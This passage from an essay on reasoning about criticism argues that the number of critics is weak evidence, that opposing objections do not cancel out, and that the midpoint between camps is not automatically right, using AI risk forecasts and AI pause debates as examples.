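Large numbers of attacks don't help much. At rates of 80% and 70%, five independent tests of this kind would raise the chance from 50% to 66%. But a hundred hostile posts from people who read one another's posts aren't independent, and may amount to a single test that many people have copied.

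Vallone and colleagues point out that journalists are presumably sometimes guilty of the bias people accuse them of. Complaints from both sides couldn't show that the Beirut coverage was fair, because partisans might have complained about slanted coverage too. The neutral students gave it 3.8, which is closer to the pro-Israeli view, but the researchers don't treat that rating as settling whether the coverage was fair. Neutral students who knew a lot about the conflict gave ratings about midway between those of the two groups, but they weren't necessarily right either.

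The critics' arguments are much better evidence than the number of critics or the side they come from. If the best-informed people in both camps have tried hard to refute a claim and produced only weak arguments, that is a good reason to take the claim more seriously.

### "Too fast" and "too slow"

The two sides' objections sometimes contradict each other, but that doesn't make the position between them the most accurate. Suppose a forecaster says that half of American firms will rely on AI for important work by 2040, while one critic says this will happen in 2030 and another says 2060. If it happens in 2031, the first critic is wrong by one year and the forecaster by nine.

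Objections to different claims don't cancel out. A doom-leaning critic can say that Buterin's defences won't be ready before superintelligence arrives, and an accelerationist can say that his soft pause would give three international bodies too much power. Both could be right, in which case d/acc would be too slow to protect people and would still create a dangerous authority. The normal technology thesis has the same problem. A few reckless users may be enough to cause a disaster, as the AI Futures Project fears, and the safety rules that Narayanan and Kapoor want may also keep useful products off the market.

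Two critics may seem to contradict each other when one says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change too slowly and the other says too fast. Both can be right if the first means what AI can do in a laboratory and the second means how soon schools and hospitals will use it.

### Halfway between what?

Some people like a middle position because it is in the middle. In *Pretending to be Wise*, Yudkowsky argues that neutrality is a definite judgement about the evidence and can be as mistaken as any other. His example is someone who says the evidence doesn't clearly favour natural selection over intelligent design. That person is wrong, because the evidence does favour natural selection, though he may sound more balanced than a passionate Darwinist. Few people would call Yudkowsky's own view of AI moderate, so he has an interest here, but the argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes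 it.

The midpoint between two views also depends on how people calculate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the sceptics ended with a median risk estimate of 0.12% and the worried participants with one of 20%. The ordinary average of those numbers is about 10%. But because the sceptics' figure is so small, it might make more sense to use the number that is as many times larger than 0.12% as it is smaller than 20%, which is about 1.5%. The first midpoint is more than six times the second, and wanting to be moderate is not a reason to choose either one over the other.

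Either camp can also change its demands without having learned anything new. If one camp wants no pause in AI development and the other wants a ten-year pause, the midpoint is five years. If the second camp starts asking for thirty years, the midpoint becomes fifteen. Anyone who reliably takes the middle therefore gives both camps a reason to exaggerate.

When many people estimate the same thing independently, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their answers removes some of the error. This is why forecasting teams often beat most of their members. But the midpoint between the two loudest judgements is different from the average of many independent ones. The members of each AI camp have mostly read the same essays and one another's posts, so if they are wrong, they are probably wrong in the same direction.

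Compromise can still make sense as a way to reach agreement. If one government wants no pause and another wants a five-year pause, they might settle on two years because each trusts the other to observe it. Both may be wise to sign, even if two years turns out to be far longer than needed or far too short to make AI safe.
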